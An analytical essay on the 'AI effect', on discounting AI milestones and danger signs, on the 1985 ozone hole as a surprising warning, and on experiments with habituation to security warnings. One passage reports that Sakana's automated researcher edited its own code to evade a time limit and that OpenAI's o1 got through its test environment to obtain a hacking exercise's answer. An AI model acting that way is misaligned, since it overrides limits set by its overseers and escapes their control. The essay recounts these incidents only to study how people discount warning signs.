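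Another cause is that the tasks left for people are the ones AI can't yet do. *Second Thoughts* considered measuring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it could handle. But once AI could handle a kind of request, programmers would use it to clear the backlog, leaving open only the requests it couldn't handle. The score would stay near zero however good AI became. Anyone who judges AI by the work people still have to do will likewise see little progress.

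### Learning from a test or making excuses

One defense of moving the goalposts is that people learn what a test measures by watching something pass it. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* uses chess as an example. In the early days of computing, the only known chess players were people, who could also do many other things, so it was natural to assume that the skills came together. Programmers then wrote software that could play chess without the other skills. Similarly, GPT-4 could pass a bar exam without the memory or reliable reasoning that a lawyer needs.

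Honest learning would produce much the same pattern that critics of this defense object to, in which people revise their standards only after a machine succeeds, and always upward. Nobody discovers that a test was too easy while machines are still failing it. Some people have also revised their views in the machines' favor. Lee raised his opinion of AlphaGo, and Hofstadter said in 2023 that language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that he found this terrifying.

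Probability gives a better way to tell the difference, because it limits how far anyone may discount a success:

odds after = odds before × P(pass if general AI is near) / P(pass if it is far off)

Suppose someone puts the chance that generally capable AI is near at 10%. They think a machine would pass a certain test with 80% probability if such AI is near and 20% if it isn't. A pass should raise their estimate to 31%. If they then learn that a narrow trick was enough to pass, they might change the 20% to 60%. Their estimate should then fall to 13%, still above the original 10%. To ignore the result completely, they would have to believe that a pass was equally likely either way.

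Small increases also add up. Ten independent passes of this weak kind would raise the estimate from 10% to 66%, so a person who dismisses each one as trivial could end up badly wrong. But this assumes independence, so how much a series of milestones should change anyone's estimate depends on how different the tasks are. Second Thoughts compares a run of AI successes to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is impressive but no reason to expect the player to win the Tour de France.

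*Summits and Goalposts* proposes a test, borrowed from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, for when critics of AI may revise their standards. Astronomers who noticed that Uranus strayed from its predicted path proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centered universe kept adding corrections that fitted old observations but predicted nothing new. By analogy, critics may revise a standard if they also say what would meet the new one.

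The essay's example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests based on François Chollet's account of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. OpenAI's o3 scored about 80% on the first version in late 2024, and leading models approached human level on the second about a year after its release in early 2025. In spring 2026, leading models scored under 1% on the third, which requires them to explore unfamiliar environments and set their own goals. Chollet and colleagues made the test harder twice, but each time they published the new version before models attempted it.

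Applied to the four milestones, the test has a less clear result:

| Milestone | Later objection | Earlier record of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Chess takes only calculation | Turing's critics called chess rule-bound in 1949 |
| Go, 2016 | The program can do nothing else | People had made this complaint about chess programs |
| Conversation, 2025 | A machine can fool people without thinking | Weizenbaum raised the problem in the 1960s |
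| Mathematics, 2026 | Solving is not understanding | Thurston argued this in 1994 |

Every objection was on record beforehand, which counts against the charge that critics make them up afterwards. However, any large debate contains so many opinions that somebody can nearly always find an early version of a later excuse. It is fairer to ask whether the same person held the same standard before and after the milestone. Hofstadter openly admitted that he did not, but for most people no record exists.

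A person can create such a record by writing down what passing a test would show and which kinds of pass wouldn't count. Second Thoughts did this for mathematics and science when GPT-4 was new. The post excluded flukes and results from special-purpose systems, and called multiple new theorems, discoveries or designs across a variety of domains "strong evidence" of an important new threshold. The medallists' description of AI in September 2026 comes close to meeting that standard. Anyone who accepted it in advance would now need a good reason to be unimpressed.

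Some critics set no milestone that would count as machine thinking, so they have none to discount later. *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, argues that a computer's feats demonstrate people's progress in instructing it, however much they look like thinking. This view is consistent, but no achievement or chart of achievements could change it.

### Discounting danger

People can lower their opinion of a machine's intelligence and still consider it just as dangerous. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands what a hospital is.

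On September 16, Green (2026) announced in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president that they were worried about the speed of AI development. Tao, who had signed the medallists' statement five days earlier, also supported the letter. He and the letter's signatories treated the results as evidence of how fast AI was moving, and were not reassured by the fact that solving problems was "only" a proxy.

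Scott Alexander argued in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that people discount signs of danger in AI the same way they discount signs of intelligence. Two incidents prompted the post. In one, an automated researcher built by the company Sakana edited its own code to get around a time limit. In the other, OpenAI's o1, known before release as Strawberry, was given a hacking exercise whose target failed to start, and it found a way through the surrounding test system to get the answer. Alexander wrote that around 2010, people would have said an AI was dangerous if it lied to users, edited its own code or hacked its way out of a test. When AI systems did these things, each case turned out to have a mundane explanation, and few people were frightened.

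The explanations were mostly correct, which makes the argument hard to judge. Neither incident did any harm, so someone who dismissed them was not necessarily wrong. As with chess, it matters whether they said beforehand what kind of rule-breaking would worry them. If people count warning signs only when they come with real damage, the signs can't alert them before the damage happens.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote approvingly that wonders become routine and then become the minimum people expect. Someone amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon asks when it will write a good novel. These rising expectations need not involve the AI effect, since the person may still think that the paragraph took intelligence. Altman also sells AI and has an interest in a calm public. He and Alexander describe the same behavior but disagree about whether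 it is worrying.

### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2017 that no milestone would bring general agreement that it was time to act. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1960s experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were sitting with two actors who ignored it.

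Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm not only informs people about a fire but also tells everyone at once that they can leave without looking foolish. He argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would have no such signal. Even the people building a technology may fail to foresee it. The physicist Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, and he built the first reactor three years later. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. At first nobody answered. Experts who won't make such predictions in advance can call any result unremarkable afterwards.

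Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, answered in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that fear of embarrassment was what mainly held people back in the smoke experiment, since calm companions are also evidence that nothing is wrong. She noted that real fire alarms often fail to get people to act, and that societies act on many risks without an alarm. She expected concern to spread through many smaller events, each making it a little easier to speak up.

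If Yudkowsky is right, people will explain away each new point on a capability chart as they did the last, and no point will be high enough to settle the matter. On Grace's view, a chart can still help if it gives some people a reason to say publicly that they are worried. The Royal Society letter looks like the kind of event she describes. Green wrote that people often respond to discussions of the risk by asking "haven't we heard this before?", and he urged mathematicians to answer loudly because they could see the progress for themselves.

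## The ozone hole of 1985 as an unexpected finding

Ozone, a gas found mostly between 10 and 40 kilometers above the ground, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. People had worried about ozone for more than a decade by then, and governments were already negotiating. They signed a treaty two years later. It is therefore hard to tell what the surprise added, although the discovery has a reputation as a warning that worked because it was unexpected and frightened the public.

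### Expectations before 1985

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

Over the next ten years, scientists kept revising their estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it went on using CFCs:

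| Assessment | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| US National Research Council, 1976 | 7.5% |
| US National Research Council, 1979 | 16.5% |
| World Meteorological Organization, 1981 | 5–9% |
| US National Research Council, 1984 | 2–4% |

Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported the rise to 16.5% and a British government view that such estimates meant little. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, reported the later, lower figures and attributed most of the swings to better laboratory measurements and to chemical reactions that earlier models had left out.

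The National Research Council's estimate fell by more than three quarters in five years, so anyone who followed it had reason to think the danger was shrinking. Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) had "Estimates Halved" in its headline.

Scientists also expected the loss to be slow. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall a forecast of about 1% per decade worldwide. The effect would appear first at a height of about 40 kilometers, where there is little ozone to lose, and natural variation would hide the overall decline for a decade or longer. Many estimates came from models that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and ignored latitude. Some models that included latitude predicted larger losses towards the poles. But Farman (1977), in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, had found only small long-term trends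 at Halley Bay and another Antarctic station.

Political interest was low too. According to *NASA and the Environment* (Lambright, 2005), the Reagan administration put proposed CFC rules on hold in 1981, and companies that had been considering substitutes relaxed. That year Donald Heath, a NASA researcher, told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that satellites showed a 1% loss of global ozone. The agency called this "mildly suggestive", and Heath did not pursue the matter.

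Heath's result is the closest thing in this history to an expected point on a chart, and hardly anyone responded to it. But Heath also recalled strong opposition and many open questions about the data, so the result may have drawn little response for reasons other than being expected.

### The drop at Halley Bay

British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the late 1950s. They report it in Dobson units (DU), which express how thick the ozone would be if all of it were brought down to sea level. The British Antarctic Survey's *Antarctic Ozone* gives 300 DU as an average amount, equal to a layer three millimeters thick. October values at Halley Bay fell from around 300 DU in the 1960s to below 200 DU in 1984.

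Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported the decline in Antarctic ozone in *Nature*, in a paper titled *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They pointed out that scientists often used models for 30 degrees north as a guide to the whole world. They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere especially sensitive to chlorine.

Satellite readings put the timing of the fall more precisely. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, list October values for the ring between 70 and 80 degrees south, which includes Halley Bay:

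| October | Average (DU) | Lowest reading (DU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 337 | 237 |
| 1979 | 333 | 235 |
| 1980 | 270 | 212 |
| 1982 | 283 | 186 |
| 1984 | 240 | 162 |

The average fell by 28% between 1979 and 1984. At the predicted global rate of 1% per decade, it would have fallen by half a percent.

The models did not predict the ozone hole because they left out the chemistry that caused it. According to a University of Reading account, thin clouds form in the Antarctic stratosphere during the very cold, dark winter. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from a harmless form into one that can destroy ozone, and the destruction begins when sunlight returns in spring. The loss was greatest in the lower stratosphere, where models described in a NASA report calculated small increases in ozone.

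The British team's delay in publishing probably made the finding more surprising. Ozone had been falling for several years before 1985, but Farman distrusted the measurements and spent two more years checking them. Readers of *Nature* then saw the whole decline at once. If the team had announced each October's value as it came in, readers would have seen a series of smaller, uneven changes and might have taken the early ones for natural variation.

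### What NASA knew

According to many textbooks, NASA's computers discarded the low readings as errors, so nobody there knew about the hole until the British announced it. Lambright repeats part of this account, writing that NASA scientists had assumed the unusual readings were wrong. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, remember the events differently.

The software compared each reading with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered total ozone from 200 to 650 DU. It flagged anything far outside this range because it could not process such readings reliably. The team was running about nine months behind, so it did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984. Gavin Schmidt, writing in 2017 on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, put the start of processing in August but agreed that people at NASA had noticed the flags.

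The team spotted the problem within hours and first suspected the satellite, which had outlived its one-year design life. After ruling this out, they compared its data with ground readings from the South Pole, which showed normal ozone levels, about twice the satellite's figure. The ground readings were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, but nobody knew that yet. New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 matched the satellite's. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but the British paper came out before the conference.

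Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, wrote to a NASA center in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 DU, but NASA had not yet processed the data. The surprise came from comparing recent Octobers with a baseline going back to the 1950s. A value of 200 DU alone would not have been startling, because satellites had occasionally recorded such values over Antarctica since 1970.

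The NASA team noticed the mismatch quickly, as Sokolov's theory would predict, but they first doubted their equipment. This was reasonable, since a reading far outside the normal range often comes from a fault. Surprise can therefore delay a warning as well as strengthen it, especially when only one instrument shows the change.

### How scientists and the public responded

Scientists acted quickly once they believed the finding. Lambright recounts that Robert Watson, who ran NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, met colleagues in March 1986 and decided to send an expedition to Antarctica. Thirteen scientists went that August and September to find out what was causing the hole, so this part of the response clearly came from the unexpected finding.

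Newspapers and television took longer to cover the hole. Rowland gave the *New York Times* a satellite map of it, and the paper printed the map on November 7, 1985, six months after the article in *Nature*. Lambright describes evening news programs repeatedly showing the colored maps. By the end of the 1986 expedition, its leader, Susan Solomon, felt that public alarm justified a press conference from Antarctica before other scientists had reviewed the results.

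The sociologist Allan Mazur found that American media covered ozone depletion prominently from 1987 to 1990, two to five years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Climate change, rainforest destruction and species extinction also got heavy coverage in those years, although experts had long known about all four problems. The ozone hole may have made editors more interested in global dangers. But the ozone coverage may also have been part of a wave of environmental news that had other causes.

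There are no good data on how much public concern rose. Pollsters do not seem to have asked the same question about ozone both before and after May 1985. Kasperson, a researcher at Clark University, wrote shortly before the United Nations environment conference of 1992 that American concern about global environmental problems had appeared only recently. This is consistent with a rise in the late 1980s but does not link it to the ozone hole. Accounts of growing public alarm are probably right, but they do not show how much of the growth came from surprise.

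A second report from 1985, based on satellite data, described large ozone losses around the world since 1979, according to a summary of the science by NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather. Ground instruments showed a smaller loss. People who became more worried about ozone after 1985 could have been reacting to this report or to the one about Antarctica.

### Other reasons why the hole caught on

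Ozone became a political issue before any surprising measurement. In 1971, a leaked article warned that a fleet of supersonic airliners would thin the ozone layer enough to cause blindness. After Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, journalists and environmental groups took it up and called for action. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, when there was little experimental evidence that ozone was disappearing.

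This episode counts against the view that only a shock can move people, because the danger was a gradual loss of ozone predicted by models. The theory was itself somewhat surprising, since it linked hair spray to cancer, but the ban came four years later, when the novelty had presumably worn off.

The link to skin cancer gave people a personal reason to care. The Los Angeles Times (1986) explained that a 5% loss of ozone would let in about 10% more ultraviolet light. It also cited a 1982 estimate that each 1% loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. The cancer risk had been part of the debate since the days of the supersonic airliner, so it cannot explain why attention rose only after 1985. But it may explain why this finding frightened people when most scientific surprises do not.

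The name and the pictures fit the timing better. According to NOAA, the term "ozone hole" comes from satellite images that showed very low ozone around Antarctica. Jack Kaye of NASA said viewers could watch the hole grow "like a living organism". Sheldon Ungar asked in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) why the ozone hole won some public understanding and concern while climate change did not. He stresses metaphors that people already knew from popular culture. People can see why a hole in a protective layer is bad without knowing any chemistry, but global warming has no such simple picture.

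An equally unexpected finding without a picture would help separate the effect of surprise from the effect of imagery. Shigeru Chubachi's work comes close. In 1984, he reported unusually low ozone over Syowa, a Japanese station in Antarctica, and Bhartia and McPeters say the report got little notice. However, he presented it at a conference, and it covered only about a year of measurements, so it could not show a long decline. The British paper is another partial test, because it had no satellite map for its first few months. It impressed scientists during that time, but the great public interest seems to have come with the maps.

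Surprise and imagery could also have reinforced each other. A map of ozone in an ordinary year would have interested few people, and unexpected numbers without a picture might have been noticed only by scientists. After 1985, expeditions and new measurements kept giving journalists news to report, which a single surprising paper could not have done for long.

### The hole and the treaty

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which recognized the problem but did not limit CFCs. The paper in *Nature* appeared two months later, so the hole's discovery cannot explain why governments began to negotiate. It could only have affected the next step, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which did limit CFCs.

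Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, played down the hole's role in those talks. One reason to take his view seriously is that scientists had not agreed on what caused the hole. Hartmann and colleagues discuss two rivals to the CFC explanation: that upward winds were bringing ozone-poor air into the Antarctic stratosphere, and that the sun's activity was increasing nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. Solomon said in 1986 that the cause was probably chemical, but many scientists and companies objected that this was premature.

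The scientific advice also focused more on global ozone than on Antarctica. According to a chapter published by the National Academies, scientists considered three scenarios for policymakers, in which CFC emissions kept growing by several percent a year, grew half as fast or stayed level. They reported their results in terms of average ozone worldwide. Renewed growth in CFC production was, according to the chapter, one of the main reasons interest in regulation had revived.

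Lambright gives the hole a larger role, arguing that its sudden discovery convinced EPA head Lee Thomas and many scientists that they had less time than they had thought. Thomas had taken over the agency in January 1985 and soon favored the widest possible ban on CFCs because of the cancer risk. Bhartia and McPeters take a middle position, writing that the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing but did a great deal to make the public and policymakers accept the phase-out of CFCs.

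These accounts can all be partly right. Negotiators could base the limits on global models and still feel pressure from a frightening discovery. The deepest hole yet recorded was forming the month they signed. But the talks had started before the discovery and had other causes, so the treaty is poor evidence that surprise was necessary for action.

The availability of substitutes also affected what governments could agree to. In the 1970s, companies could replace CFCs in spray cans fairly easily but said that replacing them in refrigerators and other uses would be harder. This helps explain why the 1978 ban covered only spray cans. The ban is weak evidence of how alarmed people were, because a cheap substitute makes a law easier to pass at any level of concern.

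### When the hole became an annual event

The hole soon stopped surprising scientists. *Recent measurements of total ozone at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1987) already described it as "now observed each year". It also got worse. A White House report from the 1990s said the hole had covered about 9.5 million square miles, an area larger than North America, every spring since 1990. The 1995 hole lasted longer than any before it.

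Mazur found that news coverage of ozone and the other global hazards fell after 1990 and recovered little between 1992 and 1996, even though the ozone hole was at least as bad as before. This is consistent with people responding mainly to unexpected change, since by then people expected the hole to return.

Other explanations fit the decline just as well. By the early 1990s, a treaty was reducing CFCs, so a reader could reasonably worry less about ozone without having got used to it. Coverage of climate change, rainforests and extinction also fell, which suggests that other subjects were displacing environmental news in general.

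Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reported that three decades after the discovery, eight in ten Spaniards thought the ozone hole was the main physical cause of climate change. They were wrong about the cause, but people can evidently remember a warning long after it has left the headlines.

The hole still opens every year, and in September 2023 it reached 26 million square kilometers, nearly twice the area of Antarctica. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover as CFCs slowly disappear from the atmosphere, though probably not to its pre-1980s state before about 2050. Readers who skip the annual news story today are ignoring a problem that governments have largely dealt with, so today's hole is a poor comparison for a danger that is still growing.

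Unusual years would better test whether surprise drives attention. The hole split in 2002, and ozone at Halley in October 2019 stayed higher than in any October since the split. Coverage should have risen in those years if it depends on surprise, even though more ozone is good news, and in the years with the deepest holes if it depends on danger. There seems to be no good count of news stories that would settle the question.

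## Experiments on repeated warnings and gradual change

Experimenters can show some people the same signal repeatedly, or a change in small steps, and compare their reactions with those of people shown something different. We can't make that comparison from the history of the ozone hole, so we can't tell from it how people would have reacted if they had learned of the same loss a little each year. The most detailed research on repetition concerns the security warnings that computers and phones display, for example before someone installs a risky program.

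### Attention to computer warnings

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. According to a news report on Packet Storm, 25 people took part and each saw 560 images. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. It fell much less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown. The researchers found the same advantage in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

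A single session cannot show whether attention returns after a rest, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 15 people through a working week in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Each day, the participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each while a device tracked their eyes. The images included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half appeared once with a warning symbol, once on a red background, once with a jiggle and once with a zoom. The researchers also added 20 new pictures of ordinary software every day to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

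On the first day, the participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 places on each warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen to 7.4. More than half of the drop came between the first day and the second.

Attention partly recovered overnight. In the researchers' statistical model, people made about 0.25 fewer stops with each repeat view on the same day, or about 0.76 fewer after three repeats. At the first view the next day, they made 0.37 more stops than at the last view the day before. They regained roughly half of each day's loss, and the rest added up over the week.

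The brain scans showed significant recovery in most of the relevant areas up to the fourth day but none on the fifth. This suggests that rest helps less and less, but the evidence is weak. A formal test of the scans found no steady decline in recovery. Vance and colleagues counted an eye-tracking test as support, but its test statistic was 2.64. Chance alone would normally produce a value at least that large about 10% of the time, which is above the usual cutoff of 5%.

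When the warnings varied, the number of eye fixations fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across days. The researchers had also predicted that attention to varied warnings would recover more overnight, but it did not.

### From attention to behavior

People can follow the advice in a familiar warning even when they barely glance at it. To find out whether repeated warnings also make people careless, Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment with 102 students over three working weeks. The researchers built an app store, told the students it had no connection with the research, and asked them to download and rank three apps a day on their own phones.

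Before each download, a box listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Some apps requested permission to delete the student's photos, record from the microphone at any time, sell browsing data or charge purchases to a credit card. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions were dangerous and had been told to refuse any app that requested a dangerous one.

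At the start, the students refused 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, those whose warning box always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose box kept changing refused 76%. They saw fewer than five boxes a day, which is a realistic pace. In the fitted model, the odds that a student would refuse a dangerous app halved after about 26 standard warnings, compared with about 58 varied ones. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, although the margin of error just includes no effect.

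The figures leave out 32 students who quit the experiment early. If the changing boxes annoyed some of them into quitting, the varied group would have kept its more patient students, and its result would look better than it should. The same team at Brigham Young University ran this experiment and the 2015 one, so a repeat by other researchers would be valuable.

The students seem to have remained concerned about the dangerous permissions even after they became less cautious. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about these permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. There was no earlier survey, so their concern may have fallen from an even higher level, and the quiz had taught them which permissions the researchers considered dangerous. Still, their answers suggest that people can stop paying attention to a warning while believing that the danger is real.

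### True warnings and false alarms

The students may have become careless because nothing bad happened when they installed a dangerous app, which would be the cry-wolf effect rather than habituation. They had been told that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps, but anyone who took the risk found that their phone was fine. Nearly two-thirds of the boxes also listed only harmless permissions, so the students could learn that a box usually didn't signal danger.

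Vance and colleagues reply that the group shown varied warnings also came to no harm, yet stayed much more cautious. This is good evidence that the warnings' appearance mattered. But caution fell by 11 percentage points in that group too, and the absence of harm could explain part of the fall in both groups. It is less likely to explain the scanner results, because those participants only looked at pictures of warnings and had no reason to expect harm.

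*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The study was observational, so these areas may have differed in other ways that the analysis missed.

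Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. The second result counts against the idea that repetition alone makes people stop responding. However, people's accounts of what they do in a tornado may be less reliable than casualty records.

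LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect of false alarms in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. The rate of false alarms varied between groups, but a slightly lower rate did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice. Telling participants the probability of freezing led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. People might likewise keep more trust in forecasts based on capability charts after a miss if the forecasts included probabilities.

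None of these experiments tests responses to a warning that keeps coming true. This is a serious gap, because METR's chart has so far tended to underestimate progress.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

Gino and Bazerman reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) that people accept cheating more readily when it grows gradually. This seemed to support the claim that gradual change escapes notice, but a later attempt to replicate the result failed.

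In the first of their four studies, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of how much money it held. The jar always held about $10. For one group the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, and for the other they stayed accurate until they jumped in round 11:

| Round | Money in the jar | Estimate, gradual group | Estimate, sudden group |
|---|---|---|---|
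| 1 | $10.01 | $10.01 | $10.01 |
| 4 | $10.01 | $11.21 | $10.01 |
| 10 | $9.99 | $13.59 | $9.99 |
| 11 | $10.02 | $14.02 | $14.02 |
| 16 | $10.03 | $14.03 | $14.03 |

In round 11, every participant saw a jar containing $10.02 and an estimate of $14.02. To approve the estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of the estimate, or 56 cents, for approving and nothing for rejecting. There was a one-in-ten chance that the computer would check their decision and fine them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off. Someone who knew the estimate was false could therefore expect to gain only about six cents by signing.

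Gino and Bazerman reported that 26% of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11, compared with 3% of the sudden group. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, approval averaged 52% in the gradual group and 24% in the sudden group. The difference in the number of approvals was almost 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Approval in the sudden group rose to 37% by round 16, so the jump seemed to lose its effect quickly.

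In a second study, 74 people reviewed 12 estimates and then made their own, and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the sudden group $10.23. If this result were sound, small steps would have shifted people's baseline as well as their willingness to sign.

Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one of the studies, and it did not confirm the original result. In February 2025, he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind papers written with Gino, that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He added that he had never had access to the raw data and lacked the data needed to reproduce the results.

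The Atlantic reports that an internal Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, not including the 2009 paper. She denies the misconduct. But a replication of the jar experiment failed, and Bazerman has no data to check, so the experiment should count for almost nothing as evidence.

Other experiments on gradual change concern people's own cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues in which getting away with small violations made larger ones easier to justify. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six more in which gradual change helped turn occasional cheating into continuous cheating. However, people who cheat have a motive to excuse each step, which people looking at a chart usually lack.

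A chart also shows the first and latest points together, whereas participants in the jar experiment saw one estimate at a time and had to remember the earlier ones. That might have made the small steps hard to notice. Even if the jar result were sound, it would apply better to people who encounter AI through a series of slightly improved products than to people who read charts. A chart could help the first group notice how far the small steps had gone.

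### How much applies to capability charts

The warning experiments suggest that people pay less attention to a familiar format and that a break restores some of that attention. How fast this happens with a chart is much less certain. Someone who sees a chart once a month would need more than two years to reach the 26 views that halved the students' odds of refusing a dangerous app. That person would also have weeks to recover after each view, while the app-store experiment had no planned break longer than a weekend. The students' pace is closer to that of someone who follows AI on social media and sees versions of the same chart several times a week.

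People can stop paying attention to a warning even when its content changes. The list of permissions in the app store differed from one download to the next, but students with the standard box still became careless. Vance and colleagues also summarize a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. Adding one higher dot to a chart with the same title, axes and colors is a similarly small change, so people may scroll past the chart without seeing how much has changed.

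Stronger content may not be enough either. In a 2007 experiment from the same list, people doing an online-banking task saw increasingly alarming security warnings, and most kept ignoring them. But those warnings were blocking a task people wanted to finish. A chart does not block its viewers from doing anything, so they have less reason to learn to dismiss it.

The students still worried about dangerous permissions at the end of the three weeks, so people may likewise stop looking at capability charts well before they stop worrying about AI.

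### Whether varied presentation could help

Varying how warnings are presented has the best experimental support of any remedy for habituation to them, and it would be easy to try with charts. In Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), Bonnie Anderson, who worked on both warning studies, said that even a few variations could make a substantial difference over time and should hold people's attention without annoying them.

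Jiggling a chart or turning it red would probably annoy people and make the chart look less trustworthy. A better approach would be to show the same progress in different ways. One update might describe a task that AI could not do a year ago, and the next might let readers watch a model do it. The researchers changed only how a warning looked and moved, so this suggestion goes beyond what they tested.

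Making a warning look different from its surroundings may also help. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments, two in the field and one with brain scans, on how habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings. Less of it carried over when the warnings looked distinct or people had to respond to them in a different way. AI companies advertise new models with rising charts, so people who are used to the advertisements may pay less attention to a warning in the same style.

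Unlike people who look at capability charts, the students already knew what to do, so a changing box only had to remind them to read the list and refuse the app. A striking new chart could regain people's attention and still leave them with no idea how to respond.

Variety could also damage trust, because someone who publishes a different measure every month may seem to be choosing whichever is rising fastest. Keeping the main chart the same and changing the examples next to it would reduce that risk and still give regular readers something new.

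## Experiments on how people react to news of AI progress

The computer-warning experiments used messages unrelated to AI. Other researchers have given people articles, forecasts, talks or tools and then asked what they thought about AI or about themselves. Their experiments mostly test whether such material changes people's views at all, which it must do before its effect can wear off.

### Ideas about what makes people human

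Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the AI effect when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people often sounded defensive about the news and turned to what AI still couldn't do. In five studies with a total of 5,111 participants, reported in *The AI Effect* (2023), they tested whether news of AI changes what people consider essential to being human.

They began with 20 human attributes, ten that people share with AI and ten that seemed distinctive to humans. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, gives the full list:

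| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humor |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognizing faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
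| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 attributes. They rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

About 800 people took part in the second study. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. The people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

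The later studies tested whether the effect could instead come from thinking of any nonhuman thing in human terms, or from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect appeared each time. In the last study, a mention that AI was advancing was enough to produce it, without an article.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would rate the shared attributes as less essential, but this did not happen. Participants considered logic just as central to human nature after reading about machines that use it.

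The result therefore supports only half of the usual account of the AI effect, in which a machine masters chess and people decide that chess never took intelligence. These participants gave more weight to attributes AI lacked and no less to those it shared, so the shared attributes became less important only by comparison. The question was also about being human, not about intelligence or danger, so someone could consider love essential to being human and still find a machine that proves theorems intelligent and frightening.

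Santoro and Monin wrote in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wondered whether regular users still feel threatened, and whether people will get used to AI's advances.

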